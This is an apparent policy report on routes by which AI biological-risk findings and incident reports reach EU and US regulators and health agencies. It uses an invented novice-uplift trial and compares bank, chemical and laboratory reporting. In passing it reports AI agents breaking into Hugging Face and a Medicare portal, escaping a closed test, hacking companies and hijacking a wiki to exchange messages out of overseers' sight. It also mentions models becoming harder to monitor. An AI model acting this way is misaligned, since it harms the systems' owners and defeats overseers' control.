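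The panel can ask for information and formally alert the office to a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But under rules from the European Commission (2025), a majority of members must support an alert, at least 31 if the panel is full. Nelson and Pannu would have to persuade 29 colleagues, most of whom study AI rather than biology. Requiring a majority makes sense for an alert that could seriously harm a company, but when a warning is urgent and rests on one small trial, the office would do better to ask its biosecurity specialists directly.

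The panel overlaps with the CBRN consortium. One member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, and another, Markus Anderljung, has published research with GovAI, one of the subcontractors. Neither organization sells AI models, so the overlap does not break the rule that members must be independent of AI providers. But the office would need to ask other members for a second opinion on the consortium's work.

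The panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. These were reasonable subjects after the summer's incidents. The Commission has not announced a similar meeting on biology.

None of this gives the office an obvious source of threat intelligence. The consortium can build scenarios about who might misuse a model, and the panel can discuss them, but neither arrangement includes access to secret information about groups seeking biological weapons.

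### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer to postpone most duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have a transitional period (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but newly released models do not.

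The mildest power is to request information. Companies must answer a formal request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also fine a company for incomplete information, so a developer that wrote "no statistically significant uplift" and then withheld the two success rates when asked would risk a fine.

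Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the office evaluate a model itself if a company's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must provide access to the model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Until August, the EU depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder observed when OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU would obtain access "if needed" once the powers took effect, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

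Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are binding in practice, because a developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A restriction or withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate under the article, but a developer would surely challenge a withdrawal without solid evidence. The office can also open a dialogue with the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

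Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum that some news reports mention is for other violations of the Act. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be more than 15 times California's $1 million penalty.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
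| Request for information | A legal basis and a stated purpose | Requests in August, and more questions for OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluation of a model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Required mitigation | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Grounds for finding it necessary and appropriate | None |
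| Fine | A violation of the rules, or refusal to cooperate | None |

### After OpenAI's notification

The office's first major case, the Hugging Face break-in, came just before these powers began. Officials quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before telling the public, and that Anthropic did the same with its own incidents. On July 31 the officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

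OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that OpenAI had reporting duties for one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale in Europe. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. But MLex (2026), in an account of the debate over changing the law, explains that nobody knows how that limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

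It would be much easier for the developer's lawyers to argue that the exemption covers a finding of biological uplift than an escape, because the novices would use the unreleased model in a controlled trial and nothing would escape. If lawmakers narrow the exemption only enough to require reports of escapes, the hypothetical developer will still have no duty to report its uplift result before release.

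The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most of the requests were apparently about copyright rather than dangerous models. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, skipping others because it had already been in close contact with them.

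The safety questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models, developers' responses to safety recommendations from outsiders, and monitoring of models after release. None of the reported topics was specifically biological, but two bear on biology. Outside evaluators might find uplift that a developer had missed, and good monitoring might reveal a customer repeatedly asking for help with a pathogen.

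In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the office had started enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the office judged insufficient. Virkkunen listed much the same topics as in August, so she may have been describing the earlier requests. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) called the matter an investigation, but the Commission had announced only requests for information.

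By November the Commission's questions were more specific. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The office was also dealing with a separate OpenAI incident, in which the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts over about two months, using it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI eventually filed an incident report, and the Commission confirmed its arrival in September but would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier said that companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about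 the measures they planned to take. The reporting system did not work until outsiders noticed the problem, which is more worrying for biology because outsiders cannot see a customer's conversations with a model.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share what they learn with one another. The office could appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, but otherwise it must rely largely on the company's account of what went wrong.

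### Strong powers and few specialists

In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter that Uuk summarized in November, three civil society groups and their co-signatories objected that the strictest rules still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

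The critics are right about staffing, but a small office can do a good deal with these powers. One competent reader can ask a developer for its raw data. Each developer's model report lists conditions that would make the risks unacceptable, and if the developer's own results meet one of them, the office can object without running any tests. Most developers would probably rather add a safeguard than risk losing access to the European market.

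The shortage of biologists matters most when the company and the office disagree about what a result means. The Commission would then need an evaluation that could support a serious and substantiated concern, and would have to defend it against a developer with far more specialists. The CBRN consortium could help if its contract allows work on short notice. The EU's process makes a hasty decision like Commerce's in June less likely, but it could take months.

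In the invented case, the office might not receive the test results until three weeks after release, unless the developer volunteered them earlier, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they reported their incidents in July. Staff could then send the results to SecureBio or a biosecurity expert on the panel, and ask the developer for the underlying records.

Suppose the experts reply within a week that the model probably helps novices but that 40 participants are too few to show how much. The developer's lawyers would argue that a result without statistical significance cannot substantiate anything. The office's best option would be to seek a binding commitment to tighter safeguards for the first few months while it ran more tests. It could plausibly get one within two months of release if it moved faster than it did after the Hugging Face break-in, when the Commission was still asking questions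 four months later. Two months might be soon enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights people had already downloaded.

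## Do reports reach health and biodefense agencies?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no regulator can take the model back. The remaining defenses lie outside the AI industry. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers more closely, laboratories can watch for unusual infections, and the police can look for anyone planning an attack. CAISI, Cal OES and the EU AI Office don't run any of these defenses, so they can only use them by passing a report, or a warning drawn from it, to an agency that can respond.

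A single warning may need to reach several agencies because, in the United States, different agencies lead on different parts of biodefense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biodefense into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who is responsible for an attack), readiness and response, and resilience.

### Five tests of a hand-off

A hand-off between agencies can fail if any of five things is missing. The office that holds the report needs legal permission to share it, a named contact at the other agency, and a channel secure enough for material that might help an attacker. The other agency needs staff with the time and knowledge to act, and it has to reply so that the sender knows someone has taken responsibility.

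Without a named contact, a report may not reach anyone who can act on it. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. Australia's national cybersecurity center could have handled the message, but OpenAI didn't send it there. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

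The reply matters most when a result is ambiguous. If the developer in the invented case wrote that its trial had found no statistically significant uplift, a health agency would need to ask how many novices in each group had succeeded. The agency probably has no contact at the developer, so the office that sent the warning would have to get the answer and pass it on.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI has the most developed route to other agencies. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024. The taskforce brings federal experts together to test models for dangers that include chemical and biological ones. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its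 national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

NIH is the only health body on that list, and it is a strange choice to receive an urgent warning because it mainly funds and conducts research. Neither the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks, nor the FBI, which investigates suspected attacks, was among the members NIST listed in March 2026. By May the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, but NIST did not name the new ones, so the CDC or the FBI may have joined.

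| Agency | Main job in biodefense | Place in TRAINS |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | Stockpiles drugs and vaccines, leads the medical response | Through NIH |
| CDC, part of the health department | Tracks outbreaks, helps laboratories identify pathogens | Not named |
| Department of Homeland Security | Develops and tests biological detectors | Founding member |
| FBI | Investigates suspected plots and attacks | Not named |
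| Pentagon | Protects troops, develops medical defenses | Founding member |
| National laboratories | Supply biologists and secure facilities | Ten founding participants |

TRAINS exists mainly to test models. Its members write benchmarks, run red-team tests and assess risks together. But one of the three goals that NIST listed in March was to pass on what the taskforce learns to the government's "national security community" so that other agencies can use it. NIST gave no example of a finding that the taskforce had distributed or of what a partner had done with it. It is also unclear whether the "national security community" includes the CDC.

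The TRAINS taskforce provides a good secure channel for sharing test results. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the taskforce, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. If a biologist from a national laboratory helps to test a model, that laboratory learns of a worrying result without waiting for a report. This is probably the most reliable way to pass on results, because the recipient already understands the test.

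Classification makes it harder, however, to warn hospitals and county health departments. Many of the people who would be the first to notice an attack work there and have no security clearance. CAISI would have to write an unclassified version of the warning for them and decide how much to leave out.

It is also less certain that CAISI is allowed to share results with a health agency. NIST's March presentation says that CAISI's agreements let it share test results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards and evaluators can improve their methods. Alerting a health agency is not one of those purposes. The agreements of May 2026 may be broader, but a Commerce Department lawyer might still have to decide whether CAISI could give the CDC the results of a trial the developer ran itself.

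### A reporting process at the Pentagon

In October 2026 the Trump administration began planning a second route for reports. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting on October 15. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of a system for AI developers to report incidents. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

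The White House's AI task force has until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess AI risks in three areas, including biosecurity.

A jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards, which may include safeguards against biological misuse. Michael's system might therefore receive a report that someone had jailbroken a model to get help with a pathogen. It is less likely to receive the uplift result in the invented case, because that case involved no hacking or jailbreak and the result would have to count as one of the "other issues".

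Voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the next day have even less to do with biology. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that they are about "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's limits. The practices also define near misses and create channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. This is progress, because neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a separate report of a near miss. But a model that helps a user with a dangerous experiment is doing what the user asked, and the guidance does not treat actions that an adversary directs as control incidents.

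Michael was still discussing the reporting protocol with companies on November 12, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. At the same meeting, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround, because the task force had threatened companies that failed to report a month earlier. Michael had promised to use export controls and other powers against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

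The offer of leniency may not do much to encourage reports of biological risks. Officials framed it around cyber incidents, and federal agencies cannot promise that a state will not sue. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, was about to expire. Even if Congress renews the act, it might not protect a developer that shares results from a trial of novices in a biology laboratory.

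The Pentagon does have advantages as a recipient, including classified networks and biodefense specialists. A former health official who led the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine in Trump's first term now works there on using AI to defend against pandemics and deter biological warfare, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Sending biological reports to that official would put them before someone who knows how long it takes to develop a medicine after a warning, but neither Stan nor Hoefer mentions a plan for Michael's staff to do so.

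### From Cal OES to a health department

SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and employees' warnings. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, they "may transmit" these documents to "appropriate state agencies" and other recipients, but must "strongly consider" any risks to public safety, security and trade secrets.

This is a reasonable precaution for a document that might describe how someone misused a model. But the statute sets no deadline for sharing an urgent report and does not require officials to weigh the risk of withholding it. A cautious official therefore has a clearer legal reason to wait than to share the report quickly.

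The state health department would surely count as an appropriate state agency. California's county health departments do much of the early work in an outbreak, but they are local bodies and the clause does not mention them. Cal OES could ask the state department to relay a warning to the counties, but this would take extra time. The clause also leaves out internal-use summaries.

It is unclear whether Cal OES has an arrangement with the state health department for AI reports. In August, its cyber center named the FBI as a partner but no health agency, and was still writing its procedures. The two departments already have to work together in other emergencies, so Cal OES could build on that relationship. They would need to agree on who takes the call, what that person may see and how quickly that person should answer.

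New York and Illinois define an incident much as California does, but Fischer and Presta note that from the start of 2027 developers there will have 72 hours to report one, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### From the AI Office to Europe's health agencies

Three EU bodies are obvious recipients of a biological warning. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) buys and stockpiles medicines and vaccines for emergencies. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) monitors infectious diseases, and Europol helps national police forces work together.

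HERA should be the easiest for the AI Office to reach, because both are departments of the European Commission. The ECDC and Europol are separate agencies, and the AI Office could share a developer's report with them only if it met the AI Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets and security interests.

Article 55 of the Act does not mention HERA, the ECDC or Europol. Developers must sometimes inform national authorities, but these are the bodies each country has chosen to supervise AI under the Act, and they are not usually health ministries or police forces. The AI Office may have made its own arrangements with the three agencies, but the article does not require it to.

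Even a good link with all three would not be enough, because national governments control most of Europe's hospitals, laboratories and police. A warning might have to reach 27 health ministries to be useful everywhere. The ECDC already exchanges information about outbreaks with national health authorities, so it would be a sensible choice to pass on an unclassified warning. HERA could help earlier by having one of its specialists read the biological parts of model reports and tell the Commission whether it has medicines for the dangers that developers describe.

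### Briefings straight from a developer

Developers have also spoken to biodefense officials directly. The Jerusalem Post, relaying an August 2026 Washington Post report, says OpenAI had recently held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the meetings. OpenAI also hosted more than 50 government experts in July 2025 to discuss how its models could help with biodefense.

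OpenAI needs little permission to brief agencies on its own results, and it evidently knows whom to invite. But a briefing differs from a report because the company chooses the agencies and the evidence, and officials may leave with a few slides and no data. OpenAI has also been working with the administration to supply Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biodefense, so officials may hear about the dangers of OpenAI's models while the company is offering them one. The briefings would be more useful if a CAISI biologist who had tested the same model attended them.

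Developers have also notified other agencies directly. According to Hoefer, Anthropic told the federal government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the department learned of the mistake in early October. In both cases, as in Australia, the company could work out which agency to notify because its model had interfered with that agency's systems or work. A finding about what novices can do with a model has no victim, so it is less obvious which agency the developer should notify.

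| Route | Permission | Named contact | Secure channel | Staff who could act | Reply | Known use for a biological warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI to other agencies through TRAINS | Probably, depending on its agreements | Yes, for members | Yes, including classified settings | Yes, at the laboratories and the Pentagon | Unknown | None that NIST describes |
| Developers to Michael's office | Yes, but protection from liability is uncertain | Michael's office | Probably | Yes, if he involves the Pentagon's biodefense staff | Not yet designed | None; still in design in November |
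| Cal OES to the state health department | Yes for incident reports, unclear for summaries | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, in an outbreak | SB 53 does not require one | None known |
| EU AI Office to HERA, the ECDC or Europol | Probably easiest for HERA | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, though national governments do most of the work | Unclear | None known |
| Developers' own briefings | Yes | Yes, for OpenAI | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI's briefings |

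### Who would answer in Washington

Two years ago, CAISI's predecessor could have reported an AI biological risk with a single call to the White House. By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to three former officials quoted in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological dangers and gave senior officials scientific advice. That team could have worked out within a day which agencies needed a warning and followed up with each of them.

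The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration cut the team and that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also shut the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit in the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that handled biological threats. This last change may be the most damaging for AI reports, because the developers and most outside biologists lack threat intelligence.

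The rebuilding began in spring 2026, when the White House reopened the pandemic office after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Experts told The Washington Post that this was not enough. A White House official said the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" but did not answer questions about staffing. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged President Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

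In August, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. The initiative could help reports reach health agencies. Cyber offices receive many of the reports about AI, and a permanent contact in the health department would give them someone to pass biological risk reports to.

Homeland Security's science directorate has also made biosurveillance, the detection of biological and similar threats, one of its three main priorities. Julie Brewer, a senior official there, promised "large investments" and new staff but did not give a sum, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, in boxes that usually hold about 16 technologies. It may add test sites in cities such as Austin,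 Miami and Seattle.

The directorate plans to build on its partnership with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which has belonged to TRAINS from the start. PNNL therefore has ties to both the people who test AI models and the people who develop biological detectors. Its staff could tell the detector teams which threats the latest models make more plausible, if the two groups talk to each other and classification rules allow it.

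### A warning without an outbreak

Health agencies normally respond to illness. A report of novice uplift gives them no patients, no suspect and perhaps no particular pathogen, so even a well-staffed agency might file it and wait.

Some of the defenses can still change, and the closest to doing so is the screening of DNA orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House released a national policy on November 5, 2026, that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify both the customer and the sequence. NIST, which houses CAISI, will write the standards, so a finding from CAISI could influence them without leaving the agency.

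The report's content would determine which check to tighten. If a model mainly helps novices carry out known procedures, suppliers should look harder at customers with no plausible laboratory or research purpose. If it helps experts design something new, the sequence check matters more. CSIS warns that suppliers mostly compare orders with lists of known dangers, and that the main federal list had only 63 entries in 2025. A new design might not match any entry. NIST would then need methods that predict what a sequence does, which take much longer to develop than a new rule about customers.

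The policy has a large gap, because it does not bind private buyers who receive no federal research money. Scientists and companies, including some DNA suppliers, have asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone. Trump had wanted a revised screening policy by August 2025, but it came 15 months later. NIST could warn certified suppliers much faster than the White House could write another policy, and suppliers outside the program could act on the same warning voluntarily.

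Homeland Security and the health department need more specific information to build detectors and stockpile vaccines, because a finding of "uplift" alone does not identify a pathogen. If the developer's results showed that the model helped most with one group of pathogens, the CDC could check whether public laboratories had working tests for that group. The health department could check how much of the relevant medicine it held and when it would expire. Both checks would cost little, but a large purchase would require much better evidence than a trial with 40 people.

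*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that treats public health preparedness as deterrence, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease that doctors can quickly contain. RAND's nine proposed measures also include restricting access to the most dangerous biological data and materials. On this view, a warning about a model's capability strengthens the case for general defenses, such as better laboratories, even before there is a specific threat. These defenses would also help in a natural outbreak.

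The FBI could probably do more with an early warning than people expect. It might have dismissed an earlier tip because the suspect had no scientific training, and investigators should revisit that tip if a model now makes up for some of the missing skill. They could also ask DNA suppliers and commercial laboratories to report suspicious orders. Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse in September 2026 and banned the accounts, but the bans only block access to Anthropic's models. An investigator could find out whether a banned user had switched to another company's model. However, the users in these cases were apparently working scientists and may have had legitimate purposes.

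None of this will happen quickly unless agencies agree beforehand on what would make them act. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. Health officials compared recent data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise in cases.

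For AI, Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment;
- someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory;
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

Panjabi pairs each trigger with an action, but the first two actions are ways to detect their triggers. Independent red-team tests would reveal the first trigger, and tools for tracing AI-generated designs would reveal the second. Only the third action, expanding the screening of DNA orders and automated laboratories, responds to a trigger.

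The invented finding comes close to Panjabi's first and third triggers, and agencies could agree now on a more precise version. For example, if a controlled trial suggested that a model raised novices' success on a weapons-related task by 10 percentage points or more, CAISI would call named contacts at the FBI, the CDC and NIST's DNA-screening program within two days. The FBI would review old tips, NIST would alert DNA suppliers, and the CDC would check its laboratory tests. The invented trial's best estimate was a gain of 20 points, so it would prompt all three calls. The result would not justify buying vaccines, and the agencies should put that in the agreement so that officials do not spend the six weeks before release arguing about it.

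## Are the reports read, and what is an unread report worth?

Even if the FBI, the CDC and NIST agreed to act on any trial that showed a gain of 10 percentage points, somebody would still have to read the report and find the gain. Critics of AI reporting laws suspect that nobody will. They expect developers to file reports that sit unread in a government database, so that companies and officials can later cite the filings as proof that the system worked.

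### What governments have disclosed

No government has published how many AI biological risk reports it has received, how many its staff have read, or how often they replied, so outsiders can only partly infer how the reports are handled.

CAISI's staff run many tests themselves, so they must know those results. But the center has not disclosed how many of its 40-odd evaluations covered biology, or whether developers have also shared results from their own tests. Its clearest known follow-up was a retest of Anthropic's safeguards in June, which concerned hacking rather than biology.

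In California, SB 53 has been in force since January, but Cal OES has not confirmed receiving any internal-use summaries. The public can also report critical safety incidents through the portal. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES "may review" these reports but does not have to, even if the report comes from a scientist who linked an illness to a model before its developer did.

The best evidence that agencies read what companies send them comes from the EU. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's break-ins and the AI Office found them insufficient, so it must have read them.

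The office also knows of at least one incident for which it had no formal report. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the office was in contact with OpenAI about this but had not received a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

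All of this was about software. There is no comparable public evidence that anyone at the AI Office has questioned the biological results in a model report.

That does not show neglect, because outsiders would see little difference between an office that carefully read every biological result and one that read none. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings from California's public records law, the AI Act protects developers' confidential information, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Each agency could show whether it reads its reports, without helping an attacker, by publishing how many it received, how long they waited for a first reading, how many led to questions, and how many it passed to another agency.

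So far, there is more evidence of companies delaying reports or never filing them than of officials ignoring them. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Lawyers disagree about which incidents companies have to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the EU but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Küsters thought the break-in was probably exempt.

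### California's first annual report

The first official figures should come from Cal OES, which must start producing an annual report on January 1, 2027. The report must give the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report. California's list of required agency reports includes an entry for it, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which already has a due date for every January through 2038.

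The first report may be nearly empty. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, and Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. If the report shows no incidents, legislators will not know whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the definition was too narrow. If it shows one or two, readers may be able to guess which company was involved, so Cal OES may give few details.

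The statute also requires Cal OES to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. That could exclude most of the detail about a biological incident. The report need not cover internal-use summaries, so a finding of novice uplift would probably not appear even in a count. It doesn't cover near misses either. If Cal OES eventually lets developers comply through a federal reporting rule, California may never receive reports of some incidents and so couldn't count them.

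The section does not require Cal OES to disclose how quickly it read a report, whether it questioned the developer, or whom it warned. But it sets only the minimum that the office must disclose, and does not appear to stop it from adding more. Cal OES could state how many summaries it received, how many mentioned biological tests, and how many of those a biologist read. Legislators would learn more from these numbers than from a count of zero incidents.

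### Millions of reports from banks

Older reporting systems have run long enough to show what happens to the reports. American banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), usually within 30 days of detecting them. Banks and other financial firms filed 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023*, or about 12,600 a day.

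Investigators do not read all the reports. In November 2018, FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, told the Senate Banking Committee that more than 100 teams of prosecutors and investigators together reviewed about 60% of them. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute of its members, which are large banks, found that among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. The institute wants lighter reporting duties, and its figure misses cases in which investigators used a report without contacting the bank, but most reports probably still lead to nothing.

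The collection as a whole is still useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 72% of their personnel had used reports from FinCEN's database, which also covers large cash transactions, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They used the reports most often to find new suspects or expand existing cases. An investigator can search the database for a name years after the bank filed the report, so a report that nobody read at the time may still help solve a crime.

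AI biological risk reports would be harder for later investigators to use than bank reports, because few investigators would know what to search for. A bank report has names and account numbers, but a summary of a novice trial may not involve a suspect. The summary is mainly useful as a warning, so someone has to read it in time to act. Cal OES might receive only 20 summaries a year, which is few enough to read them all.

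The banking system shows what could go wrong if AI laws demanded far more reports. Regulators punish banks for failing to report a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Előd Takáts (2011) used a model to show that when fines for missed reports are too high, banks file so many reports that investigators learn less from them.

### Chemical warnings that staff could not easily find

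The Toxic Substances Control Act is a closer match for the invented finding because it can require a report before anyone has been hurt. Under section 8(e), a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. An animal study can be enough. A similar rule for AI would require the invented developer to report its trial before it released the model.

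The EPA employs many toxicologists, but they did not necessarily see the notices. Sharon Lerner's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (The Intercept, 2021) reported that the agency had published 481 notices in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one since the start of 2019. Companies had sent at least 1,240 more in that time, some of which described cancer or damage to the nervous system.

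Two EPA scientists told Lerner the notices were also hard for staff to find, because the agency had not put them in the databases that risk assessors used most. One said the notices were going into a "black hole" and that staff did not evaluate them. Both spoke anonymously, and other employees may have read some of the notices. But the EPA acknowledged that it had stopped publishing them and blamed a lack of resources. It resumed publication in early 2022, after Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that represents whistleblowers, sued for the records.

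The statute had not changed, and the agency still had scientists who could understand the notices, but it lacked the money and routine work to put each notice where those scientists would see it. CAISI and the AI Office could have the same problem if they hire excellent biologists but leave a result in a folder that only the cybersecurity staff open. Publication also helped, because outsiders could see when the notices stopped appearing. If Cal OES stopped reading internal-use summaries, nobody outside the agency could tell.

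The comparison is weaker on timing. A study showing that a chemical causes cancer is still useful if someone finds it three years later. After the same delay, the model tested in an uplift trial would be obsolete, or its weights might have been online for years.

### Laboratory accidents and inspectors

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, regulates laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must notify the program immediately if it discovers a theft, loss or release, and file a written report within seven days. It must also notify law enforcement of a theft or loss.

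Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) reviewed these reports in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*. From 2004 to 2010 the CDC received 727 reports, about 104 a year, of which 88 were of losses and 639 were of releases. The releases led to 11 known infections among laboratory workers, fewer than two per 100 reports. Most reports therefore described something close to a near miss, and there were few enough for specialists to examine each one.

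Those specialists can also act. The program's inspectors can visit a laboratory without warning, and the program can suspend its registration, which stops the work. In 2007 it suspended research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella* bacteria. The university paid a $1 million fine in 2008. But the infection became known through a records request by the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, rather than through an inspection.

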